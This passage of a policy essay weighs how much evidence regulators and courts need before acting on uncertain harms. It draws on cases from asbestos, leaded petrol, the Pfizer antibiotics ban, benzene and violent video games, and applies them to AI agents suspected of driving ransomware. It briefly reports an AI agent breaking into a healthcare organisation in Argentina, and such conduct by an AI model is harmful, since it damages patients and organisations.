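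The definition also keeps the number of false alarms low, because proving that something is harmless is very hard. The international agency that classifies carcinogens had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. If all 32 unsettled cases involved regulation and proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count them but objected that the review used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain risks "real".

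Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards, though they acknowledge that another team might sort the cases differently. Their sample can't support that conclusion. The 2001 volume of *Late lessons* covered 14 hazards that its editors chose because early warnings went unheeded, and comparing the sizes of two hand-picked collections doesn't show how often each mistake occurs. The editors did ask industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones, which is modest evidence that clear cases are hard to find.

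### Swine flu and the MMR vaccine

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. Experts had never seen a new strain appear without a major epidemic following, and they advised President Ford to act. Congress approved $135 million to vaccinate the whole US population of about 200 million.

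About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme in December. By then they had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, including six deaths. The rate was one case per 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and less than one per million among everyone else. At those rates, 200 to 400 of the 40 million would develop the disorder, fewer than 40 of whom would have developed it anyway. The pandemic never came. The federal government spent over $100 million on the programme and about the same amount on more than 4,100 lawsuits, and states and cities spent $24 million.

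The decision to vaccinate may still have been reasonable at the time. The programme cost roughly $225 million, while the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccinating a fifth of the population would have prevented a fifth of such losses, the action threshold was a 16% to 29% chance of a pandemic. Many experts in early 1976 would have put the chance higher. But the government did not adjust when better evidence arrived. British researchers infected six volunteers, and only four became even mildly ill. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never openly discussed the idea.

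The MMR vaccine scare involved a wrong claim about a cause, rather than a wrong forecast as with swine flu. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children with bowel problems and autism in the medical journal *The Lancet*. Parents or doctors recalled that the first signs of autism appeared within two weeks of vaccination. The study had no comparison group. Young children receive the vaccine at about the age when signs of autism often appear, so some cases would follow it closely by chance. Large studies later found no link, and in 2004 ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew their support for the findings.

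No health authority restricted the MMR vaccine, so the review of 88 cases does not count it as a regulatory false alarm. But the accusation still did harm, because the share of two-year-olds in England who had received the vaccine fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04, which left more children vulnerable to measles. People then blamed the scare for a mumps outbreak in England and Wales, but this was largely a mistake too. According to the health department, most of the patients were young adults who had missed the vaccine because the programme began only in 1988.

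### Which mistakes people notice

The costs of preventing a harm are usually tangible, immediate and easy to assign to someone, as the preface to the first *Late lessons* volume points out. The costs of failing to prevent it are more spread out and often arrive much later. For example, a company knows what it loses when its product is banned, while a child who loses a few IQ points to lead never finds out.

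This difference pushes companies towards clearing their products of blame. Turner Brothers, a British asbestos manufacturer, made almost £9 million in profit in 1965, while workers, their families and the health service bore most of the cost of the disease. Regulators can face the opposite pressure, because victims and newspapers will blame them for allowing a dangerous product, while the people a useful product would have helped seldom know it was kept off the market. For example, people who caught food poisoning from untreated chicken in the 1970s did not complain that the FDA had been slow to approve irradiation.

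Ozonoff and Boden's reasons make regulators less willing to act once a product is in wide use, because admitting the danger then means admitting that they missed it. A dramatic event can quickly reverse this. New York banned leaded petrol when newspapers ran pictures of poisoned workers in straitjackets, but the government took half a century to act on the slow poisoning of children, which produced no such pictures.

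The public may overestimate AI's part in spectacular crimes and underestimate it in routine ones. The fake video call that cost Arup HK$200 million was news around the world, but if AI also helps thousands of ordinary fraudsters send better messages and take slightly more from each victim, no single case will reveal it. Attacks that defenders stop with the help of AI are even harder to see, since there is no incident to report.

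### What carries over to a technology that both sides use

The asbestos industry's defenders kept saying that the evidence of harm came from older, dustier factories and that conditions had since improved. Asbestos diseases took 10 to 40 years to appear, so by the time anyone could check, conditions had changed again and the defenders could give the same reply. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". The argument fits AI closely because models change within months, so a developer can answer any careful study by saying that it concerns a model no longer on sale. Regulators can counter this by requiring records from the day a model is released, so that a study is ready while the model is still in use.

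The history of leaded petrol shows the danger of relying on a company to measure the harm from its own product. Outside researchers therefore need access to AI companies' records, and some evidence that does not come from the companies.

A warning about AI will usually be weaker evidence than a cluster of mesothelioma cases was, because mesothelioma is very rare without asbestos. When doctors in South Africa traced 47 patients with the disease, they found earlier asbestos exposure in all but two. Ransomware is not tied to AI in this way, since criminals carried out the same attacks before they had AI.

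Asbestos also protected people, and in 1967 *The Lancet* argued that it could save more lives than it endangered. But by the 1970s manufacturers could replace it in most uses, so a ban removed little protection. Defenders may have no equal substitute for AI if attackers keep using it. Suppose that AI caused the net 400 extra attacks calculated earlier for the invented country, raising the total from 2,000 to 2,400. Attackers' agents added 700 attacks, and defenders' agents prevented 300. The government bans the agents, and every defender obeys. If half of the attackers' use continues, there will be 2,350 attacks, a small improvement. If 60% continues, there will be 2,420, so the ban will have made the harm worse even though the government was right that AI was driving it.

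## The precautionary principle

Calculating an action threshold requires at least rough figures for the probability that AI is the cause and for the costs of a mistake. Many supporters of the precautionary principle want guidance for cases where those figures are missing. The basic idea is that people should guard against a serious harm before anyone has proved its cause. German environmental policy adopted an early form of the principle in the mid-1970s. By 2003, at least fourteen international documents contained some version of it, according to *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003).

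Versions of the precautionary principle differ in how much evidence of a cause they require. In 1987 ministers from the countries around the North Sea agreed that they might have to control dangerous substances before there was "absolutely clear scientific evidence" of a causal link. Three years later they promised to act against some substances even where no scientific evidence proved such a link.

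### Rio, Wingspread and the European Commission

Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. They can still decline to act for other reasons, such as expense.

In January 1998, 32 scientists, scholars, activists and treaty negotiators met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin and agreed on a statement of the precautionary principle. The statement, reproduced in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautions when an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if some causal relationships are "not fully established scientifically". It also puts the burden of proof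 on whoever proposes the activity, rather than on the public.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) advises officials to begin with a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible. If it gives reasonable grounds for concern but cannot determine the risk, politicians decide whether the risk is acceptable, and they may decide to do nothing. Any measure should be proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen. They should also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and revise the measure as evidence arrives.

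The philosopher Per Sandin compared versions of the principle by four elements, which are the threat, the uncertainty, the action and the command (how strongly the principle demands the action). Hausken (2018) later expressed these elements in set theory in *Formalizing the Precautionary Principle Accounting for Strategic Interaction*.

| Element | Rio | Wingspread | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
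| Threat | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any harm to health or the environment | Effects that may breach the chosen level of protection |
| Uncertainty | No full scientific certainty | Causal links not fully established | Evaluation cannot determine the risk |
| Action | Cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures, after a look at all alternatives | Anything from a research project to a ban |
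| Command | Uncertainty may not justify delay | Precautions should be taken, and the proponent must prove its case | Officials may act, subject to conditions |

All three texts concern health or the environment, so they apply to cybercrime only by analogy, except perhaps where attacks endanger patients. But they could easily divide a government. In the earlier example of the invented country, 10 units of harm are at stake, the probability that AI agents are the cause is 0.43, identity checks cost 3 units and a suspension costs 8.

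Under the Rio wording, AI companies could not resist the identity checks just because nobody had proved that AI was responsible. They could resist the suspension as not cost-effective, because it would cost 8 units to avert an expected 4.3. Under the Wingspread wording, the companies would have to show that their agents do not add to ransomware, which they could hardly do while there was a 0.43 probability that the agents did. The government would then have grounds for either measure.

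Under the Commission's conditions, the minister would try identity checks first, because officials should consider less restrictive measures that protect equally well. Officials should also treat comparable cases alike, so the minister could not suspend one company's agents and leave a rival's equally capable agents on sale without an objective reason.

### The evidence accepted in the Pfizer case

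A European court has ruled on how much evidence is needed to justify a precautionary ban. Farmers used to add low doses of antibiotics to animal feed to make the animals grow faster. Doctors used some of the same drugs, and scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to people. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, banned four antibiotics from feed. Pfizer, the world's only producer of one of them, virginiamycin, asked the Court of First Instance to annul the ban and lost in September 2002.

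The court held that the authorities did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real, but could not rely on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk" based on scientifically unverified conjecture (Segnana, *The Precautionary Principle*, 2002). The court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), adds that a risk requires some probability of harm and that the authorities cannot insist on zero risk.

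The evidence fell well short of proof. A Danish laboratory had warned that virginiamycin in feed could produce bacteria resistant to a whole family of drugs, and that people could acquire the resistance. It saw no acute threat, since Danish doctors were not yet using those drugs. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats with new evidence of transfer. The judges also referred to three studies that the authorities had relied on to link feed to human resistance. Pfizer objected that these gave no definitive answer, but the court said the authorities did not have to wait for more research.

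The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and said that the Danish data did not justify a ban. The court allowed the Council to depart from this advice as long as it gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. The judges checked only that the Council had made no obvious error, and did not decide which scientists were right.

The jump from 1,000 to 1,500 ransomware reports and a believable story about AI would, on their own, give a minister little more than conjecture. Attacks traced to AI, such as the one in Argentina where an AI agent found its own way into a healthcare organisation, would be much more like the evidence in *Pfizer*. The Danish evidence in that case was about how resistance passes from animals to people, and the Council did not have to show that patients had already suffered. On the same reasoning, a regulator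 could restrict AI agents without first proving that they caused the national rise in ransomware reports.

In a parallel case about a different antibiotic, the court upheld a ban even though the committee had given no opinion on that drug, because enough was known about others in its class. The same reasoning would help AI regulators, since evidence about any one model soon goes out of date.

Banning the antibiotics from animal feed helped keep them effective for doctors, which protected their more valuable use. But a general suspension of AI agents would take them away from hospitals' security teams as well as from gangs. The closer equivalent would be to withhold the agents from anonymous users and let verified defenders keep them.

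### Sunstein's charge of paralysis

Sunstein, an American legal scholar, accepts that regulators should not wait for certainty and that even a low risk may justify action. But Sunstein objects to the strong form of the principle, which places the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein argues that this form "leads in no direction at all" because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the principle forbids them all.

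When attackers and defenders both use an AI system, the precautionary principle can count against both selling it and banning it. In the earlier illustration, defenders lost their agents in a ban that most gangs evaded, and the number of attacks rose from 2,400 to 2,420. Under the Wingspread wording, the company would have to prove that selling the agents was safe. The government would have to prove that banning them was safe, because the ban also threatens harm, and neither could do so.

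Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. They also neglect the side effects of regulation, such as the attacks that defenders could no longer stop if they lost their AI agents.

The economist Alan Randall, who supports a version of the principle, has two replies to Sunstein, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. He argues that Sunstein wrongly assumes that any risk, however small, is enough to invoke the principle, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. The first reply works for the Rio wording, which covers only serious or irreversible damage, but not for the Wingspread wording, which has no such limit. The second relies on cases like asbestos, where delay did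 much more harm than action would have. It is weak when defenders depend on the product, because the two risks may then be nearly equal.

Sachs defends the strong form of the principle in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, arguing that placing the burden of proof on companies makes them research the dangers of their products before harm occurs. Sachs denies that this requires them to eliminate all risk. If a product is legal until someone proves it harmful, its maker may prefer not to find out whether it is. The argument applies well to AI companies, because they hold the records that outsiders need. Shifting the burden works only if the law sets a standard that a careful company can meet, since no developer could prove that its model has never helped a gang.

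Sunstein also considers the weak form trivial, arguing that nobody demands absolute proof before acting. But the makers of leaded petrol came close to demanding it in 1925.

### Gardiner's limits on worst-case reasoning

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle based on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is far too cautious for general use. If one option yields 7 or 6, depending on luck, and another yields 15 or 5, maximin selects the first because 6 is better than 5, however likely the 15 is.

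Gardiner therefore borrowed conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and would apply maximin only where all four hold:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable results.
4. Every outcome under consideration is realistic.

The fourth condition serves much the same purpose as the court's rule against hypothetical risks. Hopster notes that other philosophers have called it an "anti-paranoia requirement".

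These limits avoid the paralysis that worries Sunstein, because the principle does not apply to ordinary risks. It does not apply to the invented country's ransomware either. The analyst's probability that AI was driving the harm moved between 0.34 and 0.55 as the evidence and assumptions changed, but that range is still precise enough to use. People care a great deal about what AI agents do for them beyond the guaranteed minimum. And 2,400 attacks a year, though worse than 2,000, are hardly a different kind of disaster. If hospitals need the agents for their own defence, suspending them could also have an unacceptable result, so a suspension would not guarantee the tolerable minimum that Gardiner's argument needs.

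The conditions might hold for an unreleased model that could realistically help someone shut down a country's power supply, if nobody could estimate the chance of that happening and people could easily do without the model. Some philosophers doubt that any single rule can settle even the clear cases. *There is no core to precaution* argues that a range of navigation practices matches people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does.

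Maximin has a further problem when a harm is already happening and the doubt is about its cause. If the minister introduces identity checks and AI is not the cause, the country pays 3 units for the checks and still suffers 10 units of ransomware:

| Units lost | AI is the cause | AI is not the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | 3 | 13 |
| No checks | 10 | 10 |

The worst result is 13 with the checks and 10 without them, so under maximin the minister should do nothing. Suppose instead that the country has no ransomware yet and it is uncertain whether AI agents will bring it. If they are harmless, the loss is 3 units with the checks and 0 without them. The worst result is now 3 with the checks and 10 without, so under maximin the minister should use the checks. Most discussions of precaution concern new products, as in this second case, so their conclusions do not necessarily apply to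 a crime wave that has already begun.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described a dying lake that iron acetate might save, though the lake might also recover or die whether or not it is treated. The chemical would harm animals that drink the water. Under the maximin rule, which compares options by their worst outcomes, it is better to leave the lake alone, because treating it could result in both a dead lake and harmed animals. Hansson accepted this as the precautionary choice.

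The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke preferred a rule called minimax regret. Regret is the gap between what a decision achieves and the best any option could have achieved in the same circumstances. The rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which for the lake is treatment. For the minister, the largest regret is 3 units with the checks (if AI is not the cause) and 7 without them (if it is), so the rule favours the checks.

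With only two possibilities, minimax regret gives the same advice as an expected-cost calculation in which the probability that AI is the cause is one half. In the earlier notation, acting when AI is not the cause leads to a regret of *C* + *M*, and failing to act when it is leads to a regret of *B* − *C*. The first is smaller than the second exactly when the action threshold, (*C* + *M*) ÷ (*B* + *M*), is below 0.5. Someone who trusts the analyst's probability of 0.43 has no reason to replace it with 0.5.

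### Steel's test of consistency

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, keeps a broader principle and adds a test to prevent paralysis. Each version of the principle specifies a harm, a standard of evidence, and a precaution to take if the evidence for the harm meets the standard. A version is acceptable only if it does not also rule out its own precaution. If several precautions pass this test, officials should take the least costly. Steel advises them to set a safety target and then use the lowest standard of evidence that gives consistent advice.

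Suppose the target is no more hospital closures from ransomware than before AI agents arrived, and officials first apply the precautionary principle to anything that could plausibly cause more closures. The agents could, so the principle supports suspending them. But suspending them could also cause more closures, because hospitals would lose tools that stop attacks. With a standard this low, the principle therefore both supports the suspension and rules it out.

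The officials then raise the standard of evidence and count only dangers supported by traced incidents. They have traced attacks in which agents broke into hospitals, but none that succeeded because a hospital lacked an agent, so the suspension now passes. If security teams produce logs of agents stopping attacks on hospitals, the suspension fails again, because there is equally good evidence that it would cause closures. The officials would have to raise the standard further or consider a different precaution, such as identity checks that let verified defenders keep their access.

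Steel's test therefore gives a definite answer where Sunstein expects none. Its weakness is that the answer depends on which evidence people happened to collect. Victims of successful attacks call in investigators, while an attack that an agent stopped may leave only a line in a log. Officials should ask defenders for those logs before suspending a model. Otherwise, the suspension may pass the test only because nobody checked for attacks that agents had stopped.

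Martin Peterson objected more generally that every serious formulation of the principle conflicts with reasonable conditions of rational choice. Randall replied that Peterson's argument assumes people can rank all the outcomes and at least compare their likelihoods, which they often cannot do in the cases the principle is meant for. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* weakens this reply by extending Peterson's result to cases where probabilities are missing and outcomes have no common scale of value. The result still concerns precaution as a decision rule, so it does not affect the Rio wording if that wording only excludes a bad argument for delay.

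### Whether precaution adds anything when *p* is known

When officials can estimate the probability that AI is the cause, the principle adds little to the calculation. Expected-cost reasoning never requires certainty, so it already satisfies the Rio Declaration. Randall's general form of the principle calls for a strong enough remedy when there is strong enough evidence of a serious enough threat, which likewise means requiring more evidence for heavier measures. The threshold formula does this with numbers, which is why logging passed at 0.43 and suspension did not.

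Someone could still want to give bad outcomes extra weight. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for focusing on the worst case. The first is that people lack precise probabilities and should decide as if the true ones were unfavourable. The second is that worse scenarios deserve more attention even when the probabilities are known. Officials can often allow for the second reason by giving catastrophes more than proportional weight when they estimate *B*, the harm a measure averts.

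Some writers would instead build caution into the estimate of *p* by giving more weight to evidence of danger than to evidence of safety. This risks counting the same concern twice. In the earlier case, where wrongly blaming AI does an extra 4 units of harm, the threshold for identity checks is 0.5, which already reflects how serious ransomware is. If an analyst then reports 0.55 instead of 0.43 because ransomware is so serious, the minister approves the checks, even though at 0.43 they have an expected loss of about 1 unit.

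The better argument for keeping the principle is about how officials behave. Defenders of precaution argue that officials doing ordinary risk management ignore small chances of disaster, give too much weight to present costs, and treat made-up probabilities as if they had measured them. The last criticism applies to the 0.43, which began with equal priors of 0.3 that nobody had measured. A rule that forbids officials from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction may improve their decisions, even if a perfectly careful official would not need it.

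### Persistent chemicals and the case for precaution with AI

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI with PFAS, a group of synthetic chemicals that persist in water and in people's blood. Around 1961, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont found that low doses of these chemicals seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. The essay argues that some harms from AI will also build up gradually among people who cannot be individually identified. Its example is a hiring system that consistently ranks some candidates slightly lower, a harm that is much harder to see than open rejection.

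The essay draws on a 1983 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which urged agencies to assess how dangerous something is separately from deciding what to do about it. Mixing the two lets officials present a political choice as a scientific finding. The essay suggests that AI developers may do the same when they choose the tests that show a model is fit for release.

Chemical regulation also shows the risk of too much precaution. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive shown to cause cancer in people or animals at any dose. When the Food and Drug Administration applied this rule to artificial sweeteners, critics complained that the doses given to rats were unrealistic. The essay accepts that the comparison with chemicals is imperfect, because small changes to an AI model can affect its safety and restrictions on AI can limit free expression.

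Opponents of the principle argue that it would slow the trial and error that produces many safety improvements. They also warn that governments could use it to protect their own industries, and the European Commission made preventing this one of its aims. A government could, for instance, cite ransomware as a reason to shut out foreign AI models. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* suggests that AI may raise problems in which nobody can assign probabilities, but warns that even there, maximin (choosing the option with the least bad worst case) has serious difficulties.

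Ransomware differs from PFAS in most respects. Victims usually learn of an attack within days, and defenders also use AI to counter AI-assisted attacks. Open models are more like PFAS because nobody can recall them once criminals have copies. Precaution is therefore most useful before an open model's release, when the developer can still test it for dangerous abilities and hold it back.

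## How much evidence laws and courts require

An evidentiary standard is the strength of evidence that a law, court or agency requires before it allows a given action. Legislators and judges have set such standards for drugs, pollution, speech and now AI. The table lists some of them, roughly from the least demanding to the most:

| Action | Area of law | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents from a company | US consumer protection | Suspicion of a breach, or even less |
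| Report a serious incident | EU rules on AI | A causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one |
| Add a warning to a drug label | US drug regulation | Reasonable evidence of a causal association |
| Phase down a petrol additive | US air pollution law in the 1970s | A significant risk of harm, which suggestive studies can establish |
| Tighten a workplace limit | US workplace safety | A significant risk at current exposure, more likely than not |
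| Make someone pay damages | Civil liability in common-law countries | A cause that is more likely than not, which courts may infer |
| Restrict protected speech | US free speech law | Proof of a direct causal link |

### Warnings and side-effect reports

American drug makers must add a warning to a prescription drug's label as soon as there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association" with a clinically significant hazard, even if nobody has definitely established the cause (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017).

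Other parts of the same drug label need different evidence. A company lists a side effect if there is some basis to believe that the drug causes it. A contraindication, a situation where doctors should not use the drug at all, must rest on known hazards, not theoretical ones. To claim that the drug works, the company needs substantial evidence from well-controlled studies. The tests are stricter where mistakes do more harm. Doctors can still prescribe a drug that has a needless warning, but a needless contraindication denies it to patients it would help.

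Needless warnings can also do some harm by distracting doctors from the important ones. The FDA (2008) therefore applied the same standard of evidence to warnings that companies add without waiting for its approval as to warnings the law requires. The consumer group Public Citizen had objected that this could delay early warnings, and saw no reason why a company that wants to warn should need as much evidence as one that has to.

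The standard of evidence for a reporting duty can also be too low. According to *Causality Assessment in Premarketing Drug Clinical Trials*, the FDA told companies in 1997 to report serious, unexpected events in drug trials whenever they could not rule out a causal link. A company can rarely rule one out for a single patient. In 2010, after receiving many uninformative reports, the FDA raised the standard to evidence that suggests a causal relationship.

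In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), investors accused the maker of Zicam, a nasal cold remedy, of hiding reports that users had lost their sense of smell. Doctors and researchers had told the company about more than ten such patients. The company argued that the reports did not matter to investors unless they were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so many.

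The Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that doctors and the FDA draw causal conclusions from other kinds of evidence, so investors may too. A rare side effect may never produce enough cases for statistical significance, and running an experiment that might harm people can be unethical.

The obvious other explanation was the common cold, which leads people to take Zicam and can also destroy their sense of smell. But one patient had lost it without having a cold. In 2009 the FDA offered a better comparison, citing 130 reports of lost smell with Zicam but few with other nasal cold remedies, whose users presumably had colds too. The comparison is rough because it doesn't account for how many people used each product, but it makes the cold a much less likely explanation.

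The Court also required more than the mere existence of adverse event reports, which does not by itself indicate a cause. The FDA had entered nearly 500,000 such reports in 2009 alone. The source, content and context of the reports matter. For AI, a survey in which victims say that attackers used it resembles a bare count of reports, while an attack that investigators reconstructed from logs resembles a doctor's detailed case report. The ruling only allowed the investors' suit to go ahead. Bexis (2011) pointed out on a blog about drug litigation that information can matter to investors without proving medical causation in court.

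### Leaded petrol and benzene

Limiting a product requires more evidence than warning about it, but American courts have accepted limits without proof of harm. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol, in stages over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon. The Clean Air Act let the agency control additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Manufacturers argued that this wording required proof that lead from petrol had caused actual harm and was dangerous by itself.

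In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments. The judges read the law as allowing action before harm occurs, because someone can be in danger without ever suffering harm. They also thought that proof might be impossible to get. Everyone was exposed to lead in the air, so researchers had no comparison group, and people also took in lead from food and old paint.

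To explain why the government could regulate leaded petrol even if it was not dangerous by itself, the judges imagined someone with 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood from the air and another 30 from food. Neither amount would be a threat alone, but together they would be. If each source had to be dangerous by itself, the government could hardly ever regulate any of them. By the same reasoning, a regulator could act against AI as one of several causes of ransomware without showing that it was the main one.

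The judges defined danger as a combination of probability and severity, so a small risk of a great harm can justify action, and so can a large risk of a small harm. The action threshold likewise falls as the harm that a measure could avert increases.

The EPA could rely on trends, imperfect data and what the D.C. Circuit called the "inconclusive but suggestive results of numerous studies", but not on "hunches or wild guesses". The court upheld the limits by five votes to four, after a smaller panel of its judges had struck them down. The judges asked only whether the agency's decision had a rational basis, not whether they would have made it themselves.

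The measure was moderate, since refiners could keep selling leaded petrol. To prohibit the additive, the EPA would have had to find that its replacement would not be equally dangerous. Under a similar condition, AI regulators would have to consider which open models criminals would use instead before banning a product. Another part of the same Act required the EPA to have evidence of an actual adverse effect before listing a pollutant, because a listing forced every state to meet national standards largely regardless of cost.

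In the 1980 *Benzene* case (*Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a limit on benzene, an industrial chemical, in workplace air. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the limit from 10 parts per million to 1. The Court accepted that benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures. But OSHA had not established that 10 parts per million was dangerous. It had presumed that no amount of a carcinogen is safe and set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. The evidence of harm at 10 parts per million was "sketchy at best", according to the lead opinion.

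OSHA estimated that only 35,000 workers would have had less exposure to benzene. Employers would have had to invest about $266 million in equipment and then spend about $34 million a year. In oil refining, the initial cost would have been $82,000 for each of the 300 workers who benefited.

Under the lead opinion, OSHA had to show that the existing limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. It did not need scientific certainty, and it could make cautious assumptions when interpreting the data. OSHA then estimated the risk and adopted the limit of 1 part per million in 1987.

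The two rulings are more compatible than they seem. The EPA had found a significant risk from the lead that city children were actually exposed to, while OSHA had made no equivalent finding. The statutes also differed, since OSHA could set only standards that were "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safety. Regulators of AI would make OSHA's mistake if they took one espionage campaign by capable spies as evidence that ordinary criminals do significant damage with the AI agents available to them.

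OSHA later applied the *Benzene* test to dust in mills that press oil from cottonseed. According to a Justice Department brief, every medical expert thought the dust had some biological effect and recommended medical checks for workers, partly to get better evidence about the risk. But the evidence did not show both that the dust posed a significant risk and that stricter limits would substantially reduce it, so OSHA could not justify such limits.

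### Violent video games

The strictest standard in the table applied to a California law that banned selling or renting violent video games to children. Games count as speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and the law restricted them because of their content. Such laws must pass "strict scrutiny", which means the government must have a compelling reason and restrict no more speech than necessary.

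In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down California's law restricting violent video games. California had relied on psychologists' studies linking the games to aggression in children. According to the Media Coalition, which opposed the law, the Court found that the studies did not prove that the games cause aggression. Most showed only a correlation, which could also arise if aggressive children prefer violent games. Even if the effects were real, they were small and about the same as those of violent cartoons, which California did not restrict.

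California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link and asked the Court to defer to the legislature's prediction, as judges had done in some earlier cases about weaker restrictions on speech. The Court refused, because under strict scrutiny the government bears the risk of uncertainty. In *Ethyl*, the companies bore much of that risk, because judges would uphold the lead limits as long as they were rational. Similar suggestive studies could therefore be enough to justify a limit on a chemical but not on speech.

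The difference comes partly from distrust of government. A government that could suppress speech on suggestive evidence could usually find such evidence against opinions it disliked. The stricter standard also means the public must tolerate some harmful speech whose effects nobody can prove. Justice Breyer argued in his dissent that the studies were good enough for the legislature to rely on, and that judges lack the expertise to choose between groups of scientists.

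The standard matters for AI because much misinformation is protected speech in the United States. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on free speech grounds. The experiments in which chatbots changed voters' opinions are better causal evidence than the studies of games, because the researchers assigned people at random. But the experiments don't isolate the effect of false claims, so they would only weakly support a law against AI-made falsehoods. A law against fraud is much easier to defend, because the First Amendment does not protect fraud.

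### Reporting duties and investigations for AI

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

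The link can be indirect. In draft guidance from September 2025, the European Commission gave the example of an AI system that misreads a medical scan, leading a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 the EU's negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

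Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This separate duty is more relevant to ransomware, because hacking agents usually run on general-purpose models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which means that a model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and must do so in one of a few listed roles, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A ransomware attack that closed one hospital would almost never qualify. A theft of more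 than $1 billion would meet the damage threshold, but the model would still have to have played a listed role. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but allows 72 hours instead of 15 days.

All these duties depend on the developer connecting its model with the harm. The company that ran the model has the logs but may never hear about the victim, and the victim seldom knows which model the attacker used. Only victims' reports can help make the connection. The developer also decides whether a link is reasonably likely, although it has an interest in finding that it is not. A low standard of evidence helps with this conflict of interest, because an honest developer must report before it is sure and a dishonest one will find it harder to justify not reporting.

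Agencies can also demand evidence. In *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026), CBS News reported that the FTC was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and that the company said the investigation could bring significant costs.

An American agency needs very little evidence to open an investigation. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate on mere suspicion, or just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. But to win a case over an unfair practice, the FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and that its benefits do not outweigh the injury. The subpoenas are therefore a way to get records that might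 settle whether either company caused harm, and are not evidence that it did.

### How courts infer a cause

Someone who sues for damages in a common-law country must usually show that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a cause of the injury. Scientific proof is not always necessary, as the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in *Snell v. Farrell* (1990). A woman in her seventies had gone blind in one eye after a cataract operation in which the surgeon noticed bleeding behind the eye and negligently continued. The bleeding could have destroyed the optic nerve, but so could her high blood pressure, diabetes or glaucoma, and neither side's expert would say which did.

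The trial judge had required the surgeon to disprove causation. The Supreme Court upheld the award but kept the burden of proof on the patient. It ruled that a judge may infer causation without positive scientific proof if the defendant offers no evidence to the contrary.

Critics complained that this inference lets judges decide by sympathy. Russell Brown, a legal scholar who later became a judge of the same court, defended it, arguing that science and law have different standards. Scientists usually withhold a conclusion unless chance alone would rarely produce the data, while a court needs only a probability above one half. If the defendant won whenever scientists were undecided, many injured people whose claims are probably true would lose.

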